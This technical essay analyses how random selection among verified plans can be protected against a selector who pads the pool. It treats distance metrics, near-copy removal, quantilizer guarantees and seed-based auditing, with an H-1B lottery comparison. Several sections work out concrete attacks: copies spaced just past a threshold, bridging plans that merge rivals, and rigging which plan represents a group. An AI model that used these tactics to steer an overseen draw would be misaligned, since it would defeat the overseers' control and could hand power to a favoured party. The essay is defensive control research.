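Total variation treats two trajectories as completely different even if they differ in one tiny detail. A *bisimulation metric* can be gentler. Two states are bisimilar if they match now and have the same probability of moving to each group of states that match in turn. This exact notion is fragile. If one schedule overheats a line with probability 0.4 percent and another with probability 0.401 percent, they aren't bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace it with a distance between states:

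d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c₁ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c₂ K(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

Here r is a reward between 0 and 1, P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state, and the weights c₁ and c₂ add up to at most 1. K is the Kantorovich distance, which measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two states, and K is the smallest possible total. In the overheating example, only 0.001 percent of the probability has to move, over a distance of at most 1, so if everything else matches, the resulting distance is at most 0.00001.

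The definition is circular, because K depends on d. Ferns and colleagues solve this by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more future step and multiplies the remaining error by c₂. With c₂ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 0.01. To compare two plans with this metric, one can add each plan's current stage to the description of the state and compare the two starting states. The plans already fix every action, so the formula no longer needs the maximum over actions.

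### What a computer can work out

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same. For any program X, one plan could wait forever while another runs X and turns on a generator if X ever finishes. The two plans behave the same only if X never finishes, so an algorithm that could always tell whether two plans behave the same would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. A verifier can still prove that some pairs are equivalent, but a selector can write copies whose equivalence is hard to prove.

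Finite models are easier, but not in every case. For labelled Markov chains, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the model's size) whether two of them produce exactly the same distribution. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) shows that an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether their total variation distance is 1, the opposite extreme. Kiefer proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the distance exceeds a given threshold between these extremes. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any precision, but this is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, which has no known fast method.

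The threshold question becomes decidable if the chain has no loops, as with a schedule that covers one day and then stops. It is still at least as hard as well-known NP problems, such as finding the best route through many cities, so solving it for large models is infeasible in the worst case.

The bisimulation metric takes less computation. Ferns and colleagues give a running time that grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states makes the computation take at least 16 times as long. This growth is polynomial, but a realistic grid model has far too many states for the method to be practical. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier method for a related distance that needed about 66 hours for chains of 82 states. The paper's own algorithm is slow in the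 worst case, but on randomly generated examples it beat methods with better theoretical guarantees.

Kiefer notes that a bisimilarity distance of this family is never smaller than the total variation distance and can be computed in polynomial time on labelled Markov chains. Two plans with a small bisimilarity distance must therefore behave alike, but plans that behave alike can also have a large one. Suppose two schedules each toss a coin to decide which of two generators starts at noon. One tosses the coin at eight in the morning and the other at noon, and the model doesn't record the coin. The trajectories have the same distribution, so the total variation distance is zero. But the bisimilarity distance, without discounting, is one half, because from eight o'clock one schedule has already fixed which generator will start and the other hasn't. A selector could use such hidden differences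 to make copies look distinct.

Simulation gives a lower bound on how much two plans differ. One can run each plan 10,000 times and compare how often some event occurs, with a standard error of at most about 0.007 on the difference. A clear gap is strong evidence that the plans differ by at least roughly that much, but plans that show no gap on that event may still differ on others.

### Planners that look for variety

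*Diverse planning* aims to produce sets of plans that are far apart. Nguyen and colleagues consider scoring a set by the smallest, largest or average distance between pairs. Padding affects these three scores very differently. Suppose the distance is 1 between different plans and 0 between copies. After the selector adds 900 copies of A to the 100 plans, the largest distance is still 1 and the average has dropped from 1 to 0.19. The smallest distance drops to 0 with the first copy and stays there.

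Many diverse planners first list the lowest-cost plans, then select a varied subset. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe one common way to make the list: find a plan, forbid that exact plan, and search again. The next result may well be the same plan with a different truck. The task in *top-quality planning* is to find every plan whose cost is within a given limit, and one version requires only one plan from each group of reorderings. This removes copies that differ only in the order of their steps, but not copies that differ only in which truck they use.

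More recent methods forbid the behaviour instead. *Behaviour Planning* divides possible behaviours into a grid, with one dimension for each feature of interest, and counts how many cells a set of plans covers. Its planner finds a plan, forbids all other plans in its cell, and repeats. 900 copies of A that all fall into A's cell add nothing to this count. The method covered more cells than an earlier diverse planner, although that planner wasn't designed for this count.

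*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the planner can only simulate the world, and *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) uses a version that drops the requirement that plans be optimal. In *Polyscene* (2026), the plans are narratives for scenario planning, and the problem definition allows any function that scores the diversity of a set of plans.

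This work helps define what a copy is, but its planner is designed to find variety, whereas a selector who pads the pool is trying to fake it. The grid's usefulness also depends on its dimensions. In the 2025 system, a domain expert defines them and a separate end user picks among the plans. A pool for a random draw would need at least that separation, with someone other than the selector defining the dimensions.

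### Three hard cases

Two schedules might be identical except that one starts every generator a second later. If the model records the state of the grid every second, no trajectory of one plan occurs under the other, and their total variation distance is 1, as large as for two schedules with nothing in common. Recording by the minute usually reduces the distance to zero, unless the shift crosses the boundary between two minutes. The metric by Ferns and colleagues works better if the reward is a quantity such as running cost, because a one-second delay changes it only slightly. But a second can also matter a lot, for instance when a generator has to connect in step with the grid, and a distance based on effects would then rightly be large.

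Even a good distance measure doesn't divide plans into clear groups. Delaying plan A by one second 3,600 times produces a chain of plans that ends with one running an hour late. Each plan is a near-copy of the one before it, but the first and last may have quite different effects. Any method that groups plans by a distance threshold has to split such chains somewhere or put very different plans in the same group.

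A harder case is a pair of plans that differ only in a branch the world model never reaches. Two schedules might give different instructions for two substations failing in the same minute, which the model treats as impossible. Their behavioural distance is then zero, even though their texts differ. The model may be wrong, in which case the instructions could matter a great deal. For counting options, it still seems right to treat the two plans as one, because a selector can write any number of different instructions for events that never happen in the model. Giving the double failure a probability of 0.1 percent would hardly change this, since the total variation distance would be at most 0.001. Judging whether those instructions are dangerous is a job for the verifier and the people who build the world model.

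In the last case, two schedules send the same commands all day, but at midnight the public grid operator holds the control keys under one and the friend's company holds them under the other. If the model records only power flows, every behavioural distance between the schedules is zero, but if it also records who holds the keys, the total variation distance is 1. A discounted metric may still be close to zero. With c₂ = 0.9 and a handover after 100 steps, the distance is below 0.00003.

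The overseer can ask the model to record who holds the keys without deciding who should hold them, which is easier than writing a complete safety specification. But this works only if somebody thinks of the keys first. If nobody does, and a clean-up step treats the two schedules as copies and keeps only one, whoever runs that step decides who controls the grid.

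## Removing near-copies before the draw

The most direct defence against padding is to find the near-copies and delete them. This takes a distance between plans, of any of the kinds already described, and a threshold t below which two plans count as one option. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of plans in the pool.
2. Join any two plans whose distance is less than t. Plans that connect through a series of joins form one *group*.
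3. Keep one plan from each group as its *representative* and discard the others.
4. Draw at random among the representatives.

A group is the procedure's estimate of a class, and the defence works to the extent that the groups match the classes. In the grid pool with 900 near-copies of plan A, the first step compares 499,500 pairs of plans. If the groups do match the classes, the procedure keeps one representative of A and its copies, 100 plans go into the draw, and A's chance returns to 1 percent, where it would stay even if another 9,000 copies were added.

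Statisticians call this grouping single-linkage clustering. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) describes an equivalent procedure that starts with every item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. Stopping once all clusters are at least t apart produces the same groups as the joins above.

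The right value of t depends on how far the copies lie from the original. The *spread*, s, is the largest distance between plan A and any of its near-copies. Let D be the smallest distance between any two of the 100 distinct plans. A threshold above s joins every copy to A. Each copy lies within s of A, so it is at least D − s from every rival, and a threshold no higher than D − s keeps the rivals out. The groups are therefore correct whenever

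s < t ≤ D − s

Such a threshold exists only if D is more than twice s. With a spread of 0.02 and distinct plans at least 0.3 apart, any threshold from just above 0.02 to 0.28 works. An overseer who can only estimate distances must also leave a margin for error at both ends of that range. But the selector decides how widely to spread the copies, and the overseer sees only 1,000 verified plans, with nothing to show which 100 are the originals.

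In a quantilized draw, near-copies must be removed before the plans are ranked. In the earlier case, A has the top score and ten copies let its class fill the top tenth. Removing the copies before ranking returns A to a 10 percent chance, while removing them afterward leaves A as the only plan in the draw.

Removing near-copies doesn't remove filler, which needn't resemble anything else in the pool. If A ranks 15th and the selector adds 15 copies and 185 varied pieces of filler, deleting the copies leaves 285 plans, with 28 places in the top tenth. A then has about a 3.6 percent chance of being drawn, up from zero in the original pool.

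### Chains of similar plans

The earlier chain of schedules, which delays plan A one second at a time until it runs an hour late, is a problem for single linkage. Suppose the distance between two schedules is the difference in their delays, and t is 60 seconds. Each schedule is one second from the next, so single linkage puts all 3,601 in one group, even though the first and last are an hour apart.

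A simple alternative is to go through the list in order and keep a plan only if it is at least t away from every plan already kept. Every discarded plan then has a close substitute in the draw. But this rule still keeps 61 of the chain's schedules, one for each minute of delay from 0 to 60. With 99 rivals in the draw, the chance of picking one of those 61 is 38 percent.

The result also depends on the order of the list. If the first entries are the schedules delayed by 0, 119, 238 seconds and so on, every other schedule in the chain is less than 60 seconds from one of them. The rule then keeps only 31 schedules, which have a combined 24 percent chance of being drawn. A selector who writes the list can choose whichever order helps most, so the order has to be set by someone else or by a random number.

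### Copies just outside the threshold

A selector who knows t can space the copies just far enough apart to avoid any joins. The number that fit depends on how many independent ways the plan can vary and how far the selector is willing to vary it. Suppose there are d such ways, such as the start times of d generators, and every version within distance R of A still benefits the friend. Let N be the largest number of versions within this radius with every two at least t apart.

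Two volume arguments put limits on N, provided that the distance behaves like ordinary distance in d-dimensional space. The first gives a minimum. Once the selector has no room for another version, every point within radius R of A is less than t from some version already placed. Balls of radius t around the N versions therefore cover the whole ball of radius R. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so N times tᵈ must be at least Rᵈ, which gives

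N ≥ (R/t)ᵈ

For the maximum, draw a smaller ball of radius t/2 around each version. These balls don't overlap, because their centres are at least t apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + t/2 around A. So N times (t/2)ᵈ is at most (R + t/2)ᵈ, or

N ≤ (1 + 2R/t)ᵈ

If R is twice the threshold t and there are d = 5 ways to vary the plan, the selector can fit at least 2⁵ = 32 versions and at most 5⁵ = 3,125. With 99 rivals, even the lower number gives A's class 32 of 131 representatives, a 24 percent chance of being drawn. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with d for the same R and number of rivals.

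| Ways to vary the plan | Fewest versions that fit | A's chance | Most that could fit | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 25 | 20% |
| 5 | 32 | 24% | 3,125 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% | 9,765,625 | over 99.99% |

For some distance measures, the selector can reach the upper limit. If the distance between two schedules is the largest change in any single start time, each of five generators can start at −2t, −t, 0, t or 2t relative to plan A. That makes 3,125 schedules, all at least t apart.

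In the earlier example, the selector could safely move ten generators by up to three minutes each. Under the same distance measure, a threshold of three minutes leaves each generator three usable start times (three minutes early, on time and three minutes late), so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions survive and A's class has a 99.8 percent chance of being drawn. A threshold of four minutes leaves two usable start times per generator, so 1,024 versions survive and the chance is 91 percent. Only a threshold above six minutes puts all the versions in one group, but it also merges any two honest schedules whose start times never differ by more than six minutes.

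A threshold above 2R always defeats spacing, because two versions within R of A can be at most 2R apart. But R depends on what the selector wants. If the friend's profit depends only on which company supplies power at six in the evening, the selector can change everything else in the schedule and keep the benefit. Versions of A could then be as far apart as the rivals are, and no threshold would merge them while keeping the rivals separate.

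Keeping the threshold t secret until the pool closes helps a little, because the selector has to guess it, and copies spaced for a low threshold would merge under a higher one. But a cautious selector can still use fewer copies and space them widely. Secrecy also gives whoever sets t some power over the result, especially if that person can see the pool first. Part of the problem is that t is a sharp cutoff, so a tiny increase in distance can turn a discarded copy into a full option. Weights that change smoothly with distance are one attempt to avoid this.

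### Joining the rivals together

The selector can also bias the draw by reducing the number of rivals in it. Single linkage merges two groups if a series of plans connects them, so the selector can add *bridging plans* that lie between rivals. Merging 90 of the 99 rivals into one group leaves 11 representatives: one for the merged group, nine for the other rivals, and A. A's chance rises from 1 percent to 9 percent without any copies of A in the pool. Merging all 99 rivals would raise it to 50 percent.

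If each of the 90 rivals is 5t from the next, five bridging plans can close each gap, and 445 can join them all. Each bridging plan must pass verification, which could be an obstacle because a schedule halfway between two safe schedules may be unsafe. For example, one safe schedule may rely on a northern power line and the other on a southern one, and the mixture may overload both.

That obstacle disappears if plans may include random choices. Suppose a bridging plan tosses a weighted coin at midnight to decide which of two rival schedules to follow all day. Its blackout probability lies between those of the two schedules, so if both are below the 1 percent limit, the mixture is too. As long as the model doesn't record the coin, the total variation distance between two such mixtures is at most the difference in their coin weights. With t = 0.1, ten mixtures with evenly spaced weights connect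 any two rivals, however different they are, and 890 connect 90 rivals. The overseer can prevent this by banning such plans, but many useful control methods rely on random choices.

The two attacks also work together. If the pool has 32 well-spaced versions of A, 90 rivals that merge into one representative, and nine rivals that stay separate, A's class has 32 of the 42 representatives, or 76 percent.

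Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, tested bridging on single-linkage clustering. They were concerned with malware, which analysts cluster into families, because malware writers can slip their own samples into the collection. The simulated attacker knew the data and the algorithm and added one point at a time. The bridging strategies placed each point in a gap between existing clusters.

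The experiments used three datasets, and each experiment ran five times. The first dataset had 80 artificial points in four clusters, and the attacker added up to 20 more. The second had 475 malware samples described by six features of their network traffic, with up to 25 additions. The third had 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, with up to ten additions.

The attacks caused a lot of damage, mostly by splitting clusters. Under the two most effective strategies, the most fragmented original cluster was split into about 3.8 pieces in the artificial data, 2.4 to 2.8 in the malware and 34 in the digits. The final clusters rarely mixed points from different original clusters. In the digit experiment, controlling 0.2 percent of the data was enough to raise the number of clusters to 100, the maximum the experiment allowed. Points placed at random had no effect on the malware or the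 digits, because the algorithm gave each one its own cluster.

The splitting occurred because the algorithm could change the number of clusters after each addition, and it chose the number that came closest to the clustering without an attack. When a bridge joined two clusters, the algorithm could separate them again by lowering its threshold, but this also broke up clusters whose members were further apart. With a fixed threshold, the bridge would have left the two clusters merged, although the experiments didn't measure how often. The design also favored the defender, because no real defender knows what the clustering would have been without the attack.

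An overseer of a pool of plans therefore can't safely undo bridges by lowering t, because the lower threshold might also split up A's group of copies. If that group broke into 34, as the worst-hit digit did, while the 99 rivals stayed separate, A's chance of being drawn would be 26 percent. Biggio and colleagues didn't test clustering methods based on averages or densities, but they think it reasonable that these would resist bridges better, because a single point between two clusters has less effect on them.

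### Choosing the representative

Someone still has to pick a representative from each group. In a tight group this choice matters little. The versions of A all do almost the same thing, so the selector can gain at most a slightly better version for the friend.

If the selector has used bridges to build a group, the choice of the group's representative can decide the outcome of the draw. Suppose the selector connects all 100 plans, including A, into one group. The draw then has only one entry, and if the selector also picks the representative, they can guarantee that A wins by picking it.

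A fixed rule for picking the group's representative would take this choice away from the selector, but the obvious rules make padding effective again. If the rule picks a member at random, adding copies of A raises the chance that one of them is picked. In a single group of the 100 original plans and 900 copies of A, A's class has a 90 percent chance of providing the representative (slightly less counting the bridging plans). If the rule picks the first plan in alphabetical order, the selector can write a version of A that sorts first. A rule that picks the most central plan, the one with the smallest total distance to the others, also favours A, because most of the group lies close to it.

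The rule could instead pick the member with the lowest score. Extra copies can then only hurt their own group in a draw that rewards high scores. But if a rival scores just above the threshold of a satisficing draw, the selector can add a slightly worse version that scores below it. The rival's group would then take the lower score and drop out. In a group made with bridges, the drop could be much larger.

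A selector may also be able to sneak a favoured plan into a rival's group. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 100 images of the digit 3 and gradually altered each one towards the most similar 6. After moderate changes, the 3s joined the cluster of 6s but still looked like 3s. If a plan that helps the friend joined a rival's group this way and became the group's representative, it would take the rival's chance in the draw.

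### Grouping programs by what they do

DeepMind's AlphaCode used behavioural grouping on a very large scale. The system, presented in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), solved programming contest problems at roughly the level of the median human competitor. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes how it generated millions of candidate programs for each problem and first discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem's description. A model then created new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on those inputs.

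The 2022 AlphaCode paper describes large-scale sampling, followed by filtering and clustering down to a small set, as essential to the system's performance. This shows that grouping by behaviour is practical for millions of short programs. AlphaCode could run each program once on the same inputs and match the results, instead of computing the distance between every pair, which would have been impractical at that scale.

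But nobody was trying to disguise copies in AlphaCode's case, and copies are easier to detect among contest programs than among plans. A typical contest problem has one correct answer for each input, so two correct programs usually give the same outputs. A safety specification allows many acceptable actions, so a selector can make copies look different. Suppose a copy of plan A takes some harmless alternative action in 5 percent of situations, and the overseer compares the two plans in 100 random situations. The chance of at least one difference is 99.4 percent, and a rule that requires exact agreement would then count the copy as a new option. A rule that tolerates a few differences would again need a threshold, with the same difficulties as before.

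The method's timing does carry over. The new test inputs were created after the programs, so no author could have tailored a program to them. An overseer of a pool could likewise choose the test situations only after the pool has closed.

### How often models repeat themselves

Near-copies can fill a pool even if nobody pads it deliberately. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) measured repetition among research ideas generated by a language model, with 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. A second model turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, where 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, have the same direction.

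Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the running total of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. A pool made this way would hold an average of 20 entries per distinct idea. If the model produced some ideas more often than others, a uniform draw would favour those ideas.

The 95 percent duplicate rate depends on the comparison rule. The rule compares each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates, so a long chain of gradually changing ideas counts as one. Comparing each idea only with those already kept could find more than 200 distinct ideas. The similarity score also measures the wording of a short description, and two ideas with similar descriptions could lead to quite different experiments. The figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate for verified plans, but it does suggest that even a pool nobody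 has padded could contain many near-copies to remove.

The models have changed a great deal since 2024, but they still tend to produce a narrow range of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reconstructed the research context that came before each of a set of published papers, had language models propose ideas from that context, and sorted both the models' ideas and the published ones into types. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and were concentrated on combining and synthesising existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields.

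This finding is about types of idea, so it gives no duplicate rate. The paper also notes that judging ideas one at a time can hide how narrow the whole set is, just as checking plans one at a time hides padding. Removing near-copies would reduce the repetition but couldn't add the kinds of plan the generator never proposes. It can also discard useful information, since several independent sources may repeat a plan because it works.

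### One chance per person

The US lottery for H-1B visas shows how removal works when it is easy to tell whether two entries are the same. These visas let employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. The law allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Since 2020, employers have registered the workers they want online, and when there are too many registrations, a computer draws among them.

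At first each registration was drawn separately, and any number of employers could register the same person. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported that multiple registrations had risen by 147 percent in a year. It reported 780,884 registrations and 110,791 selections for the 2024 fiscal year, so each registration had about a 14 percent chance, and a worker with five registrations had about a 53 percent chance of being selected at least once. Some of these workers may have had several real job offers. But SHRM also described concerns that companies were working together to register the same people, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) opened extensive fraud investigations.

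The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, then changed the lottery in *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) so that each person enters the draw once, no matter how many employers register them. Every registration must include a passport or travel document number, and nobody may be registered under more than one. If the draw selects a person, every employer who registered them can apply for the visa. DHS doesn't have to pick a representative, because the worker and the employers can decide among themselves who goes ahead.

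DHS had proposed to ban related companies from registering the same person, but it postponed the ban and noted that under the new rule such registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances.

The number of registrations has fallen sharply since then:

| Fiscal year | Registrations | How the lottery counted them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 780,884 | One chance per registration |
| 2026 | 343,981 | One chance per person |
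| 2027 | 211,600 | One to four entries per person, depending on wage |

The drop between 2024 and 2026 is 56 percent. Unlike the earlier figures, the later ones count only properly submitted registrations, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large. DHS also wrote in December 2025 that the change had reduced duplicate registrations and that few people still had more than one.

The latest drop is weaker evidence. The Miami Herald reported that USCIS presented the 38.5 percent fall for 2027 as a sign that the days of abuse were over. But the draw had already been counting people instead of registrations, so that change can't explain the new fall. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* points to several other causes, including a rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215 and a $100,000 payment for hiring someone from abroad. The higher fee may also explain part of the earlier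 decline. National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) reports that USCIS had still not released detailed selection data for 2027 at the end of July 2026.

The wage-based entries come from DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which sorts job offers into four wage levels relative to the usual pay for the occupation and area. A person at the lowest level gets one entry in the draw, and a person at the highest gets four. In effect, the government now adds copies itself, in numbers it published in advance.

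If several employers register the same person at different wage levels, the lowest level counts. This is the lowest-score rule for representatives, and DHS expects it to give people less reason to seek extra registrations. But employers could now gain by misreporting the wage, the occupation or the place of work, so DHS has added questions to the visa petition to check for this.

### Why plans have no passport

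A passport number makes duplicate registrations easy to find because a government issues it, and employers can't make up new ones for the same worker. Duplicates have exactly the same number, so a computer can find them by sorting the list, and nobody has to set a similarity threshold. An employer also can't create 32 slightly different versions of a worker, or a series of intermediate people to connect two applicants.

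Refugees and stateless people may have no passport, so DHS accepts other travel documents. Some people have two passports, and others change their name or replace a stolen document between registration and petition. Officials can handle these cases individually, and they can deny or revoke a visa after the draw if they find that someone entered twice under different documents.

An overseer could try a similar penalty for plans by rejecting the winning plan if a later check finds near-copies of it in the pool. This would need only one comparison for each of the other plans, far fewer than checking every pair. But a selector could then add near-copies of rival plans to get them disqualified. The overseer would have to prove who added the copies and why, and a plan's certificate contains neither fact.

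Plans also don't come with a number that identifies what they do. A digital fingerprint of a plan's text changes if someone renames a variable. One could measure several features of the plan's behaviour, round each measurement and use the results as an identification number. But rounding divides the possible behaviours into cells, and two almost identical plans on either side of a boundary get different numbers. With five features, 32 cells meet at every interior corner of the grid. If the selector can move plan A close to one of those corners, tiny changes can put a version in each cell. The 32 versions again give A's class a 24 percent chance of being drawn against 99 rivals.

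## Repeated plans that carry information, and weights taken from a base distribution

Removing near-copies treats every repetition as a fault. But a plan may also appear many times because it is what most competent people would do, and then the repetitions are information that the draw needs. The case against always removing them has four premises:

1. The safety guarantee of a quantilized draw compares it with a trusted base distribution, and doesn't cover a draw from any other distribution.
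2. Usually nobody can write the base distribution down, so a list of samples has to stand in for it, as the recorded demonstrations did in Carey's experiments.
3. In an honest sample, a plan's share of the entries estimates its probability. A plan with a probability of 90 percent takes up about 900 of 1,000 entries.
4. Removal gives every plan that appears at all the same weight, whether it appeared once or 900 times.

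If all four premises hold, removing repetitions from an honest sample replaces the trusted distribution with one that nobody has vouched for. Padding makes the third premise false, because the counts then reflect what the selector wanted. An honest list and a padded one can be identical, so whether an overseer should keep or remove repetitions depends on how the list was produced.

### Taylor's guarantee and its proof

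Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilized draw picks it. Let c(a) be the plan's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. The cost can be any function of the plan as long as it is never negative. Taylor's theorem states that

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

The proof has two steps, and the first is to show that Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. A plan above the cutoff has exactly this probability, and a plan below it has none. A plan at the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is 1 − D(above)/q, where D(above) is the total base probability of the plans that score higher. By the definition of the cutoff, this plan and the ones above it together have at least q of the base probability:

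D(above) + D(a) ≥ q

Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − D(above)/q ≤ D(a)/q, so the limit holds here too.

The second step multiplies both sides of Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a) and adds up over all plans:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The two sums are the expected costs, which completes the proof. It never uses any knowledge of which plans are harmful.

The limit on each plan's probability is also necessary. If another method makes one plan 50 times as likely as it was under D, and that plan carries all the hidden cost, the expected cost is also 50 times as high. If a method can pick a plan that D never produces, the expected cost has no upper bound. Among the methods that respect the limit, the quantilized draw gets the highest expected score, because it starts with the best plan and gives each plan as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left.

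Carey warns that having only samples from the base distribution D, and not D itself, may compromise the guarantee. For an honest sample, the guarantee still holds on average. Suppose the sample has N entries and the draw picks uniformly from the best qN. No entry has a chance above 1/(qN), so the expected cost is at most the sample's average cost divided by q. Over many honest samples, the sample's average cost averages out to the expected cost under D, though a single unlucky sample can be worse. Carey also warns that a system trained to imitate the top plans only approximates the right probabilities, and that problem remains.

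### What removal and padding do to the example

Suppose experienced operators, asked for tomorrow's grid schedule, would write one standard schedule 90 percent of the time and each of ten unusual schedules 1 percent of the time. Plan A, one of the unusual schedules, has the highest score, and the standard schedule has the second highest. An honest sample of 1,000 schedules would contain about 900 copies of the standard one and about ten of each unusual one.

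With q = 0.1, the draw is from the best 100 entries. Plan A fills ten of those places and the standard schedule fills the other 90, so A has a 10 percent chance of being drawn. In real samples the number of copies of A would vary, typically between about 7 and 13, and so would A's chance.

Now suppose the overseer removes all repetitions. Each of the 11 remaining plans has a weight of 1/11, or 9.1 percent. Plan A alone takes up 9.1 percentage points of the top 10 percent, so the draw picks it 91 percent of the time. Removal has the same effect even when the draw doesn't use scores. A uniform draw picks some unusual schedule 10 percent of the time from the honest sample, but 91 percent of the time from the 11 remaining plans.

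If A hides a cost of 1 and the other plans hide none, the expected cost under the base distribution is 0.01. Taylor's limit is then 0.1, which the quantilized draw from the honest sample just meets. After the overseer removes the repeated plans, the expected cost is 0.91. No selector has interfered, so the increase comes entirely from a procedure the overseer used to keep the draw fair.

Padding does similar damage. If the selector adds 100 copies of A to the honest sample, the list grows to 1,100 entries. The top tenth then has 110 places, and the 110 entries for A fill them all.

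| List used for the draw | A's weight in the list | A's chance with q = 0.1 | Compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sample of 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 times as likely |
| One entry for each plan | 9.1% | 91% | 91 times as likely |
| Honest sample and 100 added copies of A | 10% | 100% | 100 times as likely |

Taylor's theorem still holds in the last two rows, but only relative to the altered lists. For the padded one we can work out how much of the original guarantee remains. Let f be the fraction of entries that the selector added, C the expected cost under the trusted distribution, and M the highest cost any plan could have. The average cost of the padded list is then at most (1 − f)C + fM, so the draw's expected cost is at most

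((1 − f)C + fM)/q

With C = 0.01, M = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 if the selector adds nothing and about 0.2 if 1 percent of the entries are the selector's. Once f reaches q, the limit is at least M, so it gives no protection. A small amount of padding can therefore remove the protection from a draw that selects strongly on the score.

### Drawing the sample from published seeds

The overseer can avoid the choice between keeping and removing repetitions by making sure that the sample is honest. This is feasible if the base distribution is a computer model, because a model that samples at random really takes its randomness from a starting number, called a *seed*. The same model with the same settings and seed should produce the same plan every time. That allows the following procedure:

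1. The overseer publishes the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of samples and the effort that the verifier will spend on each one.
2. The overseer announces which future number from a public source such as drand will start the process.
3. When that number arrives, a published formula turns it into 1,000 seeds.
4. The model produces one plan from each seed. Every plan that passes verification enters the pool, repetitions included, with its seed number beside it.

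A later number from the same public source decides the final draw. Anyone with a copy of the model can check the pool by rerunning the seeds. They can spot an added plan because no seed produces it, and a missing plan because a seed produces it and it passes verification but isn't listed. Removing near-copies can't reveal missing plans.

An auditor doesn't have to repeat all 1,000 samples. If the selector has tampered with 100 of them, checking 50 at random has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If the selector has tampered with only ten, the chance is about 40 percent, so the auditor needs to check more samples to catch tampering on a small scale.

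Reproducing a language model's output exactly is hard because different chips, or different ways of grouping requests, can round numbers differently. A rounding difference can change one word, and everything after that word may then change. The overseer has to specify the software and hardware closely enough to prevent this, or honest samples will look tampered with.

Verification also changes the distribution, even if everyone is honest. If only half of the samples pass, each passing plan becomes twice as likely. With q = 0.1, a plan can then be up to 20 times as likely as under the original model. Effort spent on proofs also affects which plans pass, so a selector who could give up early on rival plans and work for days on a proof for plan A would again be choosing what enters the pool.

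### Weighting plans by their base probability

If a trusted model isn't good enough to invent the plans, a more capable but less trusted system can propose them, and the trusted model supplies only the weights. Each entry's weight is its probability under the trusted model, divided by the sum of these probabilities across the pool. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that language models can compute the probability of a text, by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

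Weighting plans by their probability under the trusted model works well against clumsy padding. Suppose the pool has 100 distinct plans, all equally likely under that model, and the selector adds 900 copies of A with pointless extra steps, each a thousandth as likely as the original. The copies together weigh less than one ordinary entry, so A's class has a 1.9 percent chance of being drawn, instead of the 90.1 percent it would have if all entries had equal weight. In a quantilized draw, the tie rule from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also helps, because a copy that ties with the original gets no probability if its base probability is zero.

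But the model assigns probabilities to texts, while the draw is supposed to choose between plans. Suppose each of the 100 plans has a total base probability of 1 percent, spread evenly over 1,000 natural wordings. The pool lists one wording of each plan, so all the weights are equal. If the selector then adds 900 more of plan A's natural wordings, A has 901 of the 1,000 equal weights and a 90.1 percent chance of being drawn, the same as in an unweighted draw.

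The right weight for a plan is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, which is rarely possible to compute. Ten independent steps can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and renaming things adds more wordings. The overseer can estimate the sum by drawing texts from the model and counting how many describe each plan. With 10,000 texts, the estimate for a plan with a probability of 1 percent has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. But a plan with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in the sample, and someone still has to decide which texts describe the same plan. Requiring a standard format, such as a sorted table of start times, removes many alternative wordings but not near-copies that change a detail, such as starting a generator a minute later.

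The overseer can also avoid dividing by the pool's total by drawing a text from the trusted model and accepting it only if it is in the pool. If it isn't, the grid runs on a default schedule. Plan A's chance then can't exceed 1 percent, however many of its wordings the selector lists. But the draw nearly always fails, because even the padded pool covers only 1 percent of the model's probability. Redrawing until a text matches would bring A's chance back to 90.1 percent. With a fixed number of tries, A's chance is at most that number times 1 percent.

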